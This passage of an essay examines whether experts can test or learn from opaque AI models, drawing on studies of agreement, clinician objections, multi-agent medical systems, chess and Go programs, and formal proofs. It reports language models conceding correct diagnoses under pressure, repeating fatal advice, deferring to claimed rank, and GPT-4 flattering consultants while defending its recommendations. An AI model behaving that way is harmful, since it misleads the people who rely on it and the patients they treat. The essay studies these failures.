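An expert and a model can also agree before they have combined what they know. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and the question is whether they match. The radiologist sees one coin and the model receives the other as its input. Whichever side each coin shows, both put the chance of a match at 50 percent. They agree at once, both are perfectly calibrated, and exchanging estimates again would change nothing. Yet either could work out the answer if given the result of the other's coin.

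Something similar could happen with an X-ray that may show a surgical clip. There is a problem only if the image shows a clip the patient's surgeon didn't leave in place, or doesn't show one the surgeon did. A model given only the image and a doctor who knows only the surgical history might each be unable to tell whether anything is wrong, although one sentence from either would settle it. An estimate includes only what a piece of evidence implies on its own, so when a model cannot give reasons, the expert loses any fact that matters only in combination with another.

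Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, use the same kind of example and ask when agreement can be trusted. Their answer depends on whether the two parties' pieces of evidence are substitutes or complements. Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if each is worth less once you have the other, as when a radiologist and a model both look at the same hazy patch. The two coins are complements, since each is worthless alone. If all the pieces of evidence are substitutes, two rational parties who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by pooling their evidence. Contextual information, such as the surgical history, is less likely to meet this condition.

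Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, reach a similar result without assuming perfect rationality. Roughly, they require that whenever the combined evidence would beat a constant guess, at least one party's own evidence would beat it too, if only slightly. The coins fail this test because neither party alone can do better than always saying 50 percent. The test holds for rules that add up points for separate findings, like many medical risk scores. With such rules, the two parties can match the best scoring rule on their pooled findings just by exchanging predictions.

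The coin example can also fail if the model's coin is slightly biased. If it landed heads 51 percent of the time, the radiologist would say 51 percent after seeing heads and 49 percent after seeing tails, and a perfect reasoner could infer from her estimate which side her coin showed. This fits the finding by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis that cases in which an exchange of estimates falls short of pooling the evidence are mathematically rare. But the inference works only if both sides know the exact odds and neither rounds. If the radiologist rounded, she would say "about fifty-fifty" after either heads or tails, and her estimate would not reveal her coin.

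The same ideas apply to language models that work together. In the maze experiments of *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), language-model agents with different private information send each other probabilities for the possible moves. The paper identifies conversation calibration as the condition that lets another agent rely on these messages.

### What a concession is worth

A language model can also reply in words, so the radiologist could learn from it which side its coin shows. She can object to its answer, give her reasons and see whether the answer changes. The radiologists in Lebovitz's study could have this kind of exchange with a colleague but not with their tools. How much she should infer from the model's reply depends on how it would have replied if its original answer had been right.

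Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the model's answer is wrong. She objects, and the model switches to her answer. If it switches 80 percent of the time when its original answer is wrong and 60 percent of the time when it is right, the likelihood ratio is only 1.33, and the chance that the original answer was wrong rises to 36 percent. If the second rate is 10 percent instead, the ratio is 8 and the chance rises to 77 percent, though the wording of the model's reply might be identical in both cases.

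*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured these rates. It tested eight language models on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in 21 configurations, many of which differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each model first chose a diagnosis. A scripted clinician then objected, arguing for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one if it was right. The last two columns of the table apply Bayes' rule to some of the results, again starting from a 30 percent chance that the model is wrong.

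| Model | Conceded when wrong | Conceded when right | Chance it was wrong if it concedes | Chance it was wrong if it holds firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 94% | 75% | 35% | 10% |
| GPT-5, no extra reasoning | 86% | 46% | 45% | 10% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 12% | 7% | 44% | 29% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26% | 6% | 65% | 25% |

GPT-4o changed its answer almost every time it was challenged, so a clinician could infer almost nothing from the change. GPT-5 with high reasoning rarely changed its answer, and when it did, its original answer was fairly likely to have been wrong. But it also kept about three quarters of its wrong answers, so a clinician could infer very little when it didn't change. Without extra reasoning, a clinician could learn more from GPT-5 keeping its answer than from it changing its answer. Lopez and colleagues call models that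 almost always change their answers "conformist" and those that rarely do "dogmatic". Most of the models that were easier to correct were also easier to mislead.

The calculation assumes two possible diagnoses, but there are usually more. The model and the clinician may therefore both be wrong, and a model that concedes may only be replacing one mistake with another. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact numbers matter less than the large differences between them.

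They also differ from task to task. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, tested GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 on 308 multiple-choice questions about common clinical situations. In one experiment, a clinician told GPT-4o that it was wrong and named another answer, with or without a supporting argument. The arguments for correct answers came from the question set, while the researchers had GPT-4o itself write plausible arguments for wrong answers beforehand.

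| Objection to GPT-4o | Conceded when wrong | Conceded when right | Chance it was wrong if it concedes | Chance it was wrong if it holds firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another answer, no argument | 19.6% | 1.2% | 88% | 26% |
| Another answer with an argument | 93.5% | 31.2% | 56% | 4% |

GPT-4o distinguished good arguments from bad ones far better on these questions than on the journal's cases, where it conceded to nearly every argument. It was presumably more competent on the exam questions. An expert therefore can't rely on a model's general reputation for keeping or changing its answers when challenged, and needs to know how often it concedes on cases like her own.

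Judging by the table, giving reasons also seems to have a drawback. When the clinician offered an argument, GPT-4o corrected nearly all of its mistakes, but it also gave up almost a third of its right answers. It conceded less often to a bare objection, and those concessions were much stronger evidence that it had been wrong. The figures for wrong answers come from only 92 trials, though, and other models may behave differently. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis 43 percent of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 74 percent when the clinician gave none. The researchers suggest that it may have treated a bare assertion as an authoritative judgment.

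### When the model repeats the expert's own view

An expert can also influence a model before it has given any answer. Lopez and colleagues had the models diagnose each case alone, and then again after seeing a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. One version of the list contained the correct diagnosis. The other left it out and recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might take, some of them dangerous. With both versions, the prompt told the model to analyze the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

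With the good list, the models included the correct diagnosis among their suggestions 20 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 configurations improved. Some of this gain was probably copying, since the correct diagnosis was on the list. With the misleading list, the models included the correct diagnosis about 5 points less often on average. GPT-4o fell the most, by 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

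The models also adopted harmful advice. Clinicians rated how much harm each bad recommendation could do. GPT-4o repeated 78 percent of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of its 20 runs on the relevant case, compared with an average of 32 percent across all configurations.

A doctor who enters her own diagnosis and then sees it in the model's answer may take the answer as a second opinion, when it partly repeats her own. If this makes her more confident, she is making an extreme version of the mistake of treating shared evidence as independent. She is also less likely to notice the mistake than when a model openly changes its answer to agree with an objection, because the repeated diagnosis appears as part of the model's own analysis.

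The adviser's stated rank also affects how often a model adopts the advice. Zhu, Pan and colleagues gave models the same answers but attributed them to clinicians of different rank. When GPT-4o would otherwise have chosen a different answer, it adopted the one attributed to a medical student 2 percent of the time and the one attributed to a specialist 13 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 3.5 and 14 percent. Correct answers attributed to a medical student made both models slightly less accurate than they were without advice.

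Giving specialists more weight is reasonable in itself, because they are right more often. But a model cannot check a claim about rank or past performance. When the prompt included an invented record of nine earlier cases in which the physician had been right and the model wrong, GPT-4o corrected 59 percent of its errors, compared with 23 percent without any such record. It also abandoned 12 percent of its right answers, up from 3 percent.

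GPT-4o also changed a correct answer in about 1 percent of cases when one physician named a wrong alternative, and in 22 percent when three did. When a user repeated "I disagree with your diagnosis" for ten rounds without adding anything, GPT-4o changed its correct answer at least once in 23 percent of cases, although it often changed back. Someone who keeps objecting until the model agrees therefore learns very little from its agreement. She can't rely on the model's stated confidence either. In one test with a physician who supposedly had a perfect record, GPT-4o reported an average confidence of 91.5 percent in its wrong answers and 92 percent in its right ones.

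### When the model argues back

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by defending its answer more strongly the more an expert questions it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz, Kate Kellogg and colleagues. (Lifshitz was also one of the three researchers at the hospital with the lung tool.) The team followed 72 Boston Consulting Group management consultants as they used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and examined what happened when the consultants tried to check the model's suggestions.

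When questioned, GPT-4 usually produced more statistics and information to support its original recommendation. If a consultant pressed further, its replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions led to a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to the consultant's feelings. One reply contained an apology "for the confusion", followed by a suggestion that the consultant had not provided any financial data. *Validating LLM Output?*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, adds that the volume of unrequested analysis could overwhelm people and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

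Apologies like these make a model seem to change its answers more readily than it does. A consultant who reads "You are correct in your assessment" may think she has won the argument even though the recommendation hasn't changed. She should see whether the answer changed and, if it didn't, whether the reply contains anything new that she can check.

The blogger Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. The second objection is more serious because, if nobody can say which brand was the right choice, the study can't show whether GPT-4 defended bad recommendations harder than good ones. A colleague who is right will also bring up more evidence when someone doubts her. The finding is still a reason to be cautious about using the conversation itself to check the model's recommendations.

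GPT-4 defended its answers, while GPT-4o changed its answer after nearly every objection. They are different models, but the consultants also mostly asked for clarification or justification, whereas the clinicians in the two medical studies asserted that another answer was right. Asking a model to justify an answer invites a defense of it. An expert looking for weaknesses may do better to ask for the strongest evidence against the answer, though none of these studies tested that.

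### When several models agree

Randazzo's team recommends that companies use "judge agents", language models that criticize another model's output. In medical systems built on a similar principle, several agents take on roles such as radiologist or surgeon, discuss a case and produce a joint answer. An expert might reasonably trust an answer more if it has already survived objections from several specialists.

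In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined how multi-agent systems reach agreement. They identified ten recurrent failures from the records of earlier discussions, then had an automated auditor look for them in 14,400 cases, using six system designs and six sets of medical questions. Discussion did not reliably improve the answers. Some systems did better than a single model, but many did worse where the single model was already good.

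In 98 percent of cases, at least one agent repeated an initial view when it should have re-examined the evidence. In 29 percent, the system accepted a claim because of the role of the agent that made it. In one case, two agents chose the same answer about a CT scan of the pelvis, but the final answer followed a third agent because that agent was labeled "Radiology", although the label does not give an agent a radiologist's training. In another case, three agents picked the same answer using incompatible rules for staging cancer, and the summary described the conflict as a difference in terminology.

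Reliance on roles became more common as discussions went on, from 35 percent the first time a system combined the agents' views to 69 percent the third time. Part of this increase may be because the cases that reach a third round are probably harder. The automated auditor was also somewhat stricter than the medical experts who checked its work, so the true rates may be a little lower. But in about 5 percent of all cases, the majority overruled an agent that had the correct answer, and a doctor who saw only the final answer would not know that the agents had disagreed.

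The example of the two coins showed that parties with different evidence can agree without pooling it. These agents, by contrast, have little to pool, because they usually look at the same case and often run on the same underlying model. Agreement among five of them is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five doctors who have each examined the patient.

### Making an objection a real test

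An expert's objection tests a model's answer only if the model is more likely to change that answer when it is wrong than when it is right. The model's reply must therefore depend on the evidence in the objection, not on who is objecting or how often. The model should also give its answer before it receives hers, because otherwise it may just copy her view. And the exchange has to take place while the decision is still open. The lung tool answers independently and in time, but it can't reply to objections.

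An expert rarely knows how often a model concedes when its original answer was right. She could get a rough idea by occasionally raising an objection she knows to be unsound, as the researchers did on a larger scale. If the model concedes to that objection, its other concessions are weak evidence that she was right. A few attempts won't give her a reliable rate, so the hospital or the vendor would have to test the model systematically and repeat the tests after updates.

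She depends less on these rates if the reply points to something about the patient that she can check, such as a spot that stops abruptly in the next image. The best replies therefore give her evidence directly, as "mine is heads" would in the coin example.

Researchers have tried several ways to make models less easily swayed by users. Lopez and colleagues tested three prompts. One added a sentence to the clinician's input that began "I am not confident in my reasoning", another told the model that the clinician was inexperienced, and the third did both. Without extra reasoning, GPT-5 had included the correct diagnosis in 76 percent of runs when it worked alone and 65 percent after the misleading list. All three prompts closed that gap, and the models tested with them still benefited from good lists. But the prompts did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous recommendations.

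The researchers also ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. The share of potentially fatal recommendations that models repeated fell from 32 to 5 percent, but the filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful recommendations.

For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer before telling it anything about the clinician's reasoning. This seems to conflict with the advice that experts should form their own view before seeing the model's. A hospital can follow both recommendations by recording the clinician's answer and the model's answer before sharing either with the other.

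More reasoning before the answer helped some models resist bad input, but it also made GPT-5 much harder to correct. Zhu, Pan and colleagues found a simpler way to make GPT-4o keep its answers. When the prompt stated that the current clinical guideline supported its original answer, the model almost never gave up a correct one, even under pressure from a hospital committee. But it never looked up the guideline, so the same sentence might be just as likely to make it keep a wrong answer. The prompts about the clinician's uncertainty look more promising because they preserved the benefit of good input. However, Lopez and colleagues tried them only on the clinician's opening list, not on objections, so they may not make a model's concessions any more informative.

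## Whether experts learn anything lasting from opaque models

If a radiologist corrects a model's diagnosis, or corrects her own because of the model's, one patient's report improves. She has learned something lasting only if she also reads later scans better without the model.

### A test with the model switched off

To test for a lasting revision, researchers can measure how well experts do alone, let them work with a model for a while, and then measure them alone again. The second measurement has to use new cases, because experts may remember the old answers. The test also needs a comparison group that practiced without the model, since people improve with practice anyway. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 nodules alone, 90 with the model, and 84 alone on new scans a month later. If colleagues who practiced without the model went from 80 to 83, she learned very little from it, even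 though she found more nodules while using it.

Some computer scientists call a program "ultra-strong" only if people who learn from it do measurably better than people who study the examples by themselves. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) applied this standard to explanations generated with language models, which were meant to teach people to pick the most informative examples to learn from. Participants trained on electrical circuits and then took tests in two related domains. The explanations were not yet good enough to teach them this skill.

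How well people do with a model's help can be a poor measure of what they have learned. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants with an AI assistant did much better while they had it, but had no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. Those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). Participants who had used the assistant still rated their success in the unassisted rounds higher than the comparison group rated its own.

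*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a different test, in which a person studies one of a model's concepts and then predicts how the model will apply it to new examples. This measures how well the person understands the model. A radiologist could learn to predict which ribs the tool will circle by mistake, which would help her overrule it but wouldn't make her better at finding nodules.

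### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach some of the world's best chess players concepts that seemed to exist only in AlphaZero. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations.

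The researchers did not know in advance what they were looking for, so they started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves. These positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training. For each one, they took the continuation that AlphaZero rated best and several that it rated worse.

As the network processes a position, it produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for a second list, the concept vector v, that gives the best continuation a higher score than the worse ones. To get the score, they multiplied each activation by the matching entry in v and added up the results. If z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t moves into the best continuation, and z⁻ₜ for those t moves into a worse one, the problem is:

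minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Minimizing the sum pushes most entries of v to zero, so the vector picks out the few activations that matter. A vector of all zeros would meet the condition trivially, so the search has to exclude it. Suppose the network had only three activations, and they were (2, 5, 1) in the best continuation and (2, 1, 3) in a worse one. The vector (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 5 and 1, which suggests that the second activation reflects something the good plan has and the bad plan lacks. The real network has up to 16,384 activations in the layers the researchers searched. The problem is still manageable because it is convex, which means that if no small change can improve a solution, no other solution is better.

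Many vectors found this way are useless or represent familiar ideas, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions, tested it on the others, and compared the results with those of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

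The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers extracted the main patterns in the network's activations from two sets of games, one played by AlphaZero and one by human grandmasters. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector twice, once from each set, using the same number of patterns both times. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. A concept could still pass if grandmasters knew it but rarely had occasion to play it.

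The surviving concepts were still unnamed lists of numbers. To teach them, the researchers looked for other chess positions in which a concept's vector scored AlphaZero's best continuation above a worse one, and turned these into puzzles. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles for three or four concepts each. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no descriptions of the concepts and no labels showing which puzzles belonged together.

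| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 or 16 (47% or 44%) |

(The published table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain it reports, 6 points, fits 7 of 16.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. This detour, which seems to waste a move, draws the pawn forward and weakens the shelter around Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

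All the players improved, but there were only four, and the third player's gain amounts to two puzzles. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the spread of gains and losses across the concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors from zero, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

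The study also had no control group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's strange solutions, a player may start looking for strange moves in general without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players at this level already look for unusual ideas. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games and then solved the same final puzzles. The researchers made this comparison for the student network but not for the grandmasters.

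A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. This standard is reasonable because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, but a different move may sometimes be just as good. The final puzzles also tested the same concepts as the lessons. The results show that the players could apply an idea to a new position, but not that they would remember it a year later or win more games.

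Still, the experiment is the clearest evidence that experts can learn something from an opaque model and apply it to new cases. The grandmasters got no verbal explanation, but they saw how play would continue after each move and could work through it on the board. The radiologist, by contrast, sees only a circled spot, which doesn't show her what to look for in other images.

Some of what a model has learned may not be teachable in this way, because the method finds only concepts that correspond to a simple direction in the activations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tried to detect six familiar human concepts, such as control of the center, in the activations of a different chess network. Their accuracy was up to 85 percent in the early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers. The parts of the network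 closest to its final choice of move may therefore be the hardest to put in human terms, although simple detection methods can also miss concepts that the network represents in a more complicated form.

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, analyzed over 11.6 million decisions by top players. The quality of their moves improved fairly steadily over four decades, and the arrival of neural-network programs in the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player in style, but a change in style doesn't necessarily improve a player's moves. Top players had already been training with superhuman chess programs for well over a decade, so they may have had less left to learn.

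### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

No Go program could beat the best professionals until March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol. Professionals can train with programs at home but have to play official matches without them, so their match records are close to a test of how well they play unaided.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) evaluated more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program called KataGo estimated the chance of winning after the player's move and after its own best move. The score was 100 minus the difference, so a move that gave a 52 percent chance of winning scored 97 if KataGo's move gave 55 percent. Scores barely changed from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply.

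Players could have achieved this by memorizing the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99 percent of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before, so players can hardly have memorized the right answer. Moves 21 to 50 had still improved.
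- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's best line, where a memorized sequence would be of no use. These had improved too.

Players had also started to leave known sequences earlier in the game. This remained true when the researchers counted only new moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also remained true when they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, so that a move copied from a program would be less likely to count as new. The new moves had also improved. Before 2016, the first new move of a game scored on average 0.61 points below other moves. Afterwards, new moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

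These tests make pure memorization unlikely, but some are weaker than they look. Training programs show several good moves for a position, so a player may have memorized the program's second choice, which would count as a move of her own. Players can also prepare for an opponent's most common deviations. The later moves are the best evidence because nobody can prepare for most of those positions. A player who still handles them better must have learned something more general, though the study can't show what it is.

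An earlier paper, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), compared two ways of learning from a Go program, using 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. For the first year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, players could study AlphaGo's moves but only guess at the plans behind them. After the free program Leela Zero came out in October 2017, they could enter any position and see the program's candidate moves, its estimate of each move's chance of winning, and its predicted continuation of the game.

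Players hardly improved in the first period. In the second, they improved markedly in each player's first 50 moves, but not visibly after that. South Korea's compulsory military service provided a further comparison, because it cut some young men off from the programs for at least six months. Players in the army did not improve after Leela Zero's release, while the others did. This makes it less likely that the whole profession was getting better for some unrelated reason. But soldiers could play in tournaments no more than once a month, so they also missed ordinary practice.

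The paper concludes that players learned once they could observe the AI's "reasoning processes", which seems to overstate what they saw. Leela Zero displays evaluations and likely continuations, but doesn't explain why one position is better than another. Players may have learned more because they could immediately check any position with it, including ones they had just misplayed. They also had more time to absorb the new ideas. In any case, they benefited from exploring the consequences of moves, which were much like the continuations the chess grandmasters saw.

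The players' skill seems to have mattered as well. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied corner openings, the standard exchanges of eight moves that players had refined over centuries. One pattern had almost never appeared before 2017 but soon became the most popular, accounting for 18.7 percent of all corner openings. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 percent of the openings played by the top tenth of professionals, and 52.6 percent of those played by the bottom tenth. Their explanation is that only the strongest players understand the programs' moves well enough to know how to continue, since the programs don't give reasons for them.

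That is plausible, but a popular opening is also the easiest thing to play from memory. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found in 749,190 moves that players improved most early in the game and chose the program's suggested moves more often. Either explanation would fit these results, since the best players may have understood more or just prepared more thoroughly.

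Professional play also became somewhat less varied. According to *The dual edges of AI*, the four most common corner patterns rose from between 8 and 13 percent of the total to 37 percent. A standard measure of concentration rose tenfold, as it would if players went from choosing equally among 200 patterns to choosing equally among 20. This is compatible with the rise in original play, because players can combine the same few corner patterns into new whole-board positions. But if the programs all misjudge one of those patterns, fewer professionals now play anything that would reveal the error.

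### When a model points to something experts can establish themselves

Scientists can use a model to find a claim and then test the claim without the model, so that they don't have to rely on its judgment. Davies and colleagues did this for knots in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021). A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians describe it with numbers that stay the same however the loop bends. Some of these numbers, such as the signature, come from algebra, while others, such as the volume, come from the geometry of the space around the knot. The mathematicians on the team suspected that the two kinds were related but didn't know how.

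Researchers trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric numbers. The network did far better than chance, which suggested that the two were related. The researchers then measured how sensitive the prediction was to each input and found that three mattered most. The mathematicians combined these three into a new quantity, called the natural slope, and conjectured that it is roughly twice the signature, with an error limited by the knot's volume.

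The conjecture held in several large sets of examples, but it was false. The mathematicians constructed knots that broke it, added another geometric quantity, the injectivity radius, and proved a corrected version. For every knot K of the kind they studied (hyperbolic knots), there is a fixed constant c such that

|2 × signature(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × volume(K) / injectivity radius(K)³

The proof does not use the network, so the theorem would be true even if the network had a bug, and any knot theorist can apply it without running a model. The sensitivity measurements did not have to explain the network faithfully, because the mathematicians needed only a hint about where to look. They still needed a great deal of expertise to choose the inputs, recognize what the three numbers had in common, and find the counterexamples.

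A 2025 case in biology relied on an experiment instead of a proof. Researchers from Google and Yale University used C2S-Scale, a language model trained on gene activity data from single cells, to look for a drug that would make tumors more visible to the immune system. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, which lets immune cells recognize the dangerous ones, but many tumor cells display too few. The researchers wanted a drug that would make cells display more fragments only where a low level of interferon, an immune signal, was already present. They used the model to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs with and without that signal.

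One of the drugs the model predicted was silmitasertib, which no published study had linked to this effect. The team then tested it on a type of human cell that was not in the model's training data. The drug alone did nothing and a low dose of interferon had a modest effect, but the combination increased the display by roughly 50 percent. The researchers now have laboratory evidence for a claim they had no particular reason to believe before, and other laboratories can repeat the experiment without the model. However, the evidence comes from cells in a dish, and many treatments that work there fail in patients.

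These researchers learned less from their model than the knot theorists did from theirs. They used its prediction without examining how the model reached it, so they know one new fact about one drug. The knot theorists found a quantity they can use in other problems. In both cases, the model's track record matters only for deciding which of its suggestions are worth testing. If nine out of ten suggestions are wrong, the researchers waste time testing the wrong ones but don't end up believing them.

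### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can accept an entire proof from a model without trusting the model, because a program called a proof checker can test every step against fixed rules of logic. The proof must be written in a formal language. If every step passes, the conclusion follows from the axioms, no matter who or what produced the proof.

In December 2026, Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem in this way. A square matrix of complex numbers always has at least one direction in which it only rescales, so it maps the line in that direction into itself. The problem asks whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions, that is, whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the whole space and the zero vector alone, into itself. Many operators do. For example,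 the operator that shifts an infinite list of numbers one place to the right and puts a zero in front turns any list that begins with zero into another list that begins with zero.

A five-page paper signed by Anthropic's model Claude answers the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) on the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

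A mathematician who had expected the answer to be yes should now change her mind, even if she doesn't know how often the model is right. She must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, because a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. But reading a statement and its definitions takes much less work than checking a proof. Radiologists have no comparable way to check a model's output. A biopsy can often confirm a diagnosis, but it is invasive, and its result applies to one patient.

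The expert will still know the answer when the model is switched off, so her revision is lasting in that sense, but she may not be able to do anything new with it. We could test this by asking her about a different class of operators and seeing whether she can adapt the construction. If she has only read that the checker approved the proof, she knows that a counterexample exists but is no better prepared for the next problem.

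Twenty-five Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, raised this concern in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that the real goal of mathematics is understanding and that solving problems is only a proxy for it. Solving a famous problem used to be good evidence that somebody understood it, because people rarely solved one without understanding it. With a machine-checked proof from a model, mathematicians can have the solution before any of them understands it. But every step of the proof is open to inspection, so they can study it for as long as they like, which the radiologist can't do with the circle.

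### Losing skill

Experts can also get worse at working alone. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced an AI system to highlight suspected growths on the screen. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without the system (145 of 648).

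The drop of 6 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be pure chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The obvious interpretation is that doctors who get used to a highlighted screen search less carefully without one, but the patients weren't randomly assigned. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from anything else that changed over the same period.

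Something else probably changed too. The centers performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more rushed. And when they used the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier, although such systems usually raise detection rates. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that even the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, in which case part of the drop has nothing to do with skill. Randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for some months, and then testing them all without it, could settle the question.

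Randomized experiments of this kind exist for non-experts. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports several, with 1,222 participants who worked on mathematics or reading comprehension. Participants given an AI assistant did better at first, but after the researchers took it away, they did worse and gave up sooner than those who had never had it. This happened after a single brief period of use, so it seems unlikely that they had lost an ability they already had. They may just have had less practice on the task, or found it discouraging to go back to working alone. An endoscopist who has done thousands of examinations would presumably be less affected by missing an hour of practice, but she might use the AI every day for years.

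Results from other studies vary with how people use the help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practiced mathematics with a chatbot. They did better during practice than students without the chatbot, but worse when they later worked alone. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm. In a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues, people performed better while using AI, but using it had no effect on their performance afterwards. Buçinca and colleagues ran an experiment on recommending exercises in which some participants received contrastive explanations, which compare the AI's choice with an alternative. These participants later made better decisions alone than those whose explanations only justified the AI's choice. This result makes sense if people learn most from seeing where their own answer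 went wrong.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had participants solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could request help from an AI, and varied how much a request cost. People made more requests when they cost less. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and those who put more independent effort into the puzzles gained more skill. Weaker solvers may ask for more help, so Wu and colleagues used a statistical model to separate participants' initial ability from their gains. Even so, participants chose how hard to think, and those who thought harder may have been faster learners anyway.

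If independent effort does protect skill, the order of work affects future cases as well as the current one. The lung radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed read each scan in full before they opened the tool's results, so they kept practicing, and each unexpected mark gave them a chance to see what they had missed. The Polish doctors saw the tool's highlights while they were still searching. A hospital could test whether this difference matters by having its radiologists read a set of new scans without the tool every few months.
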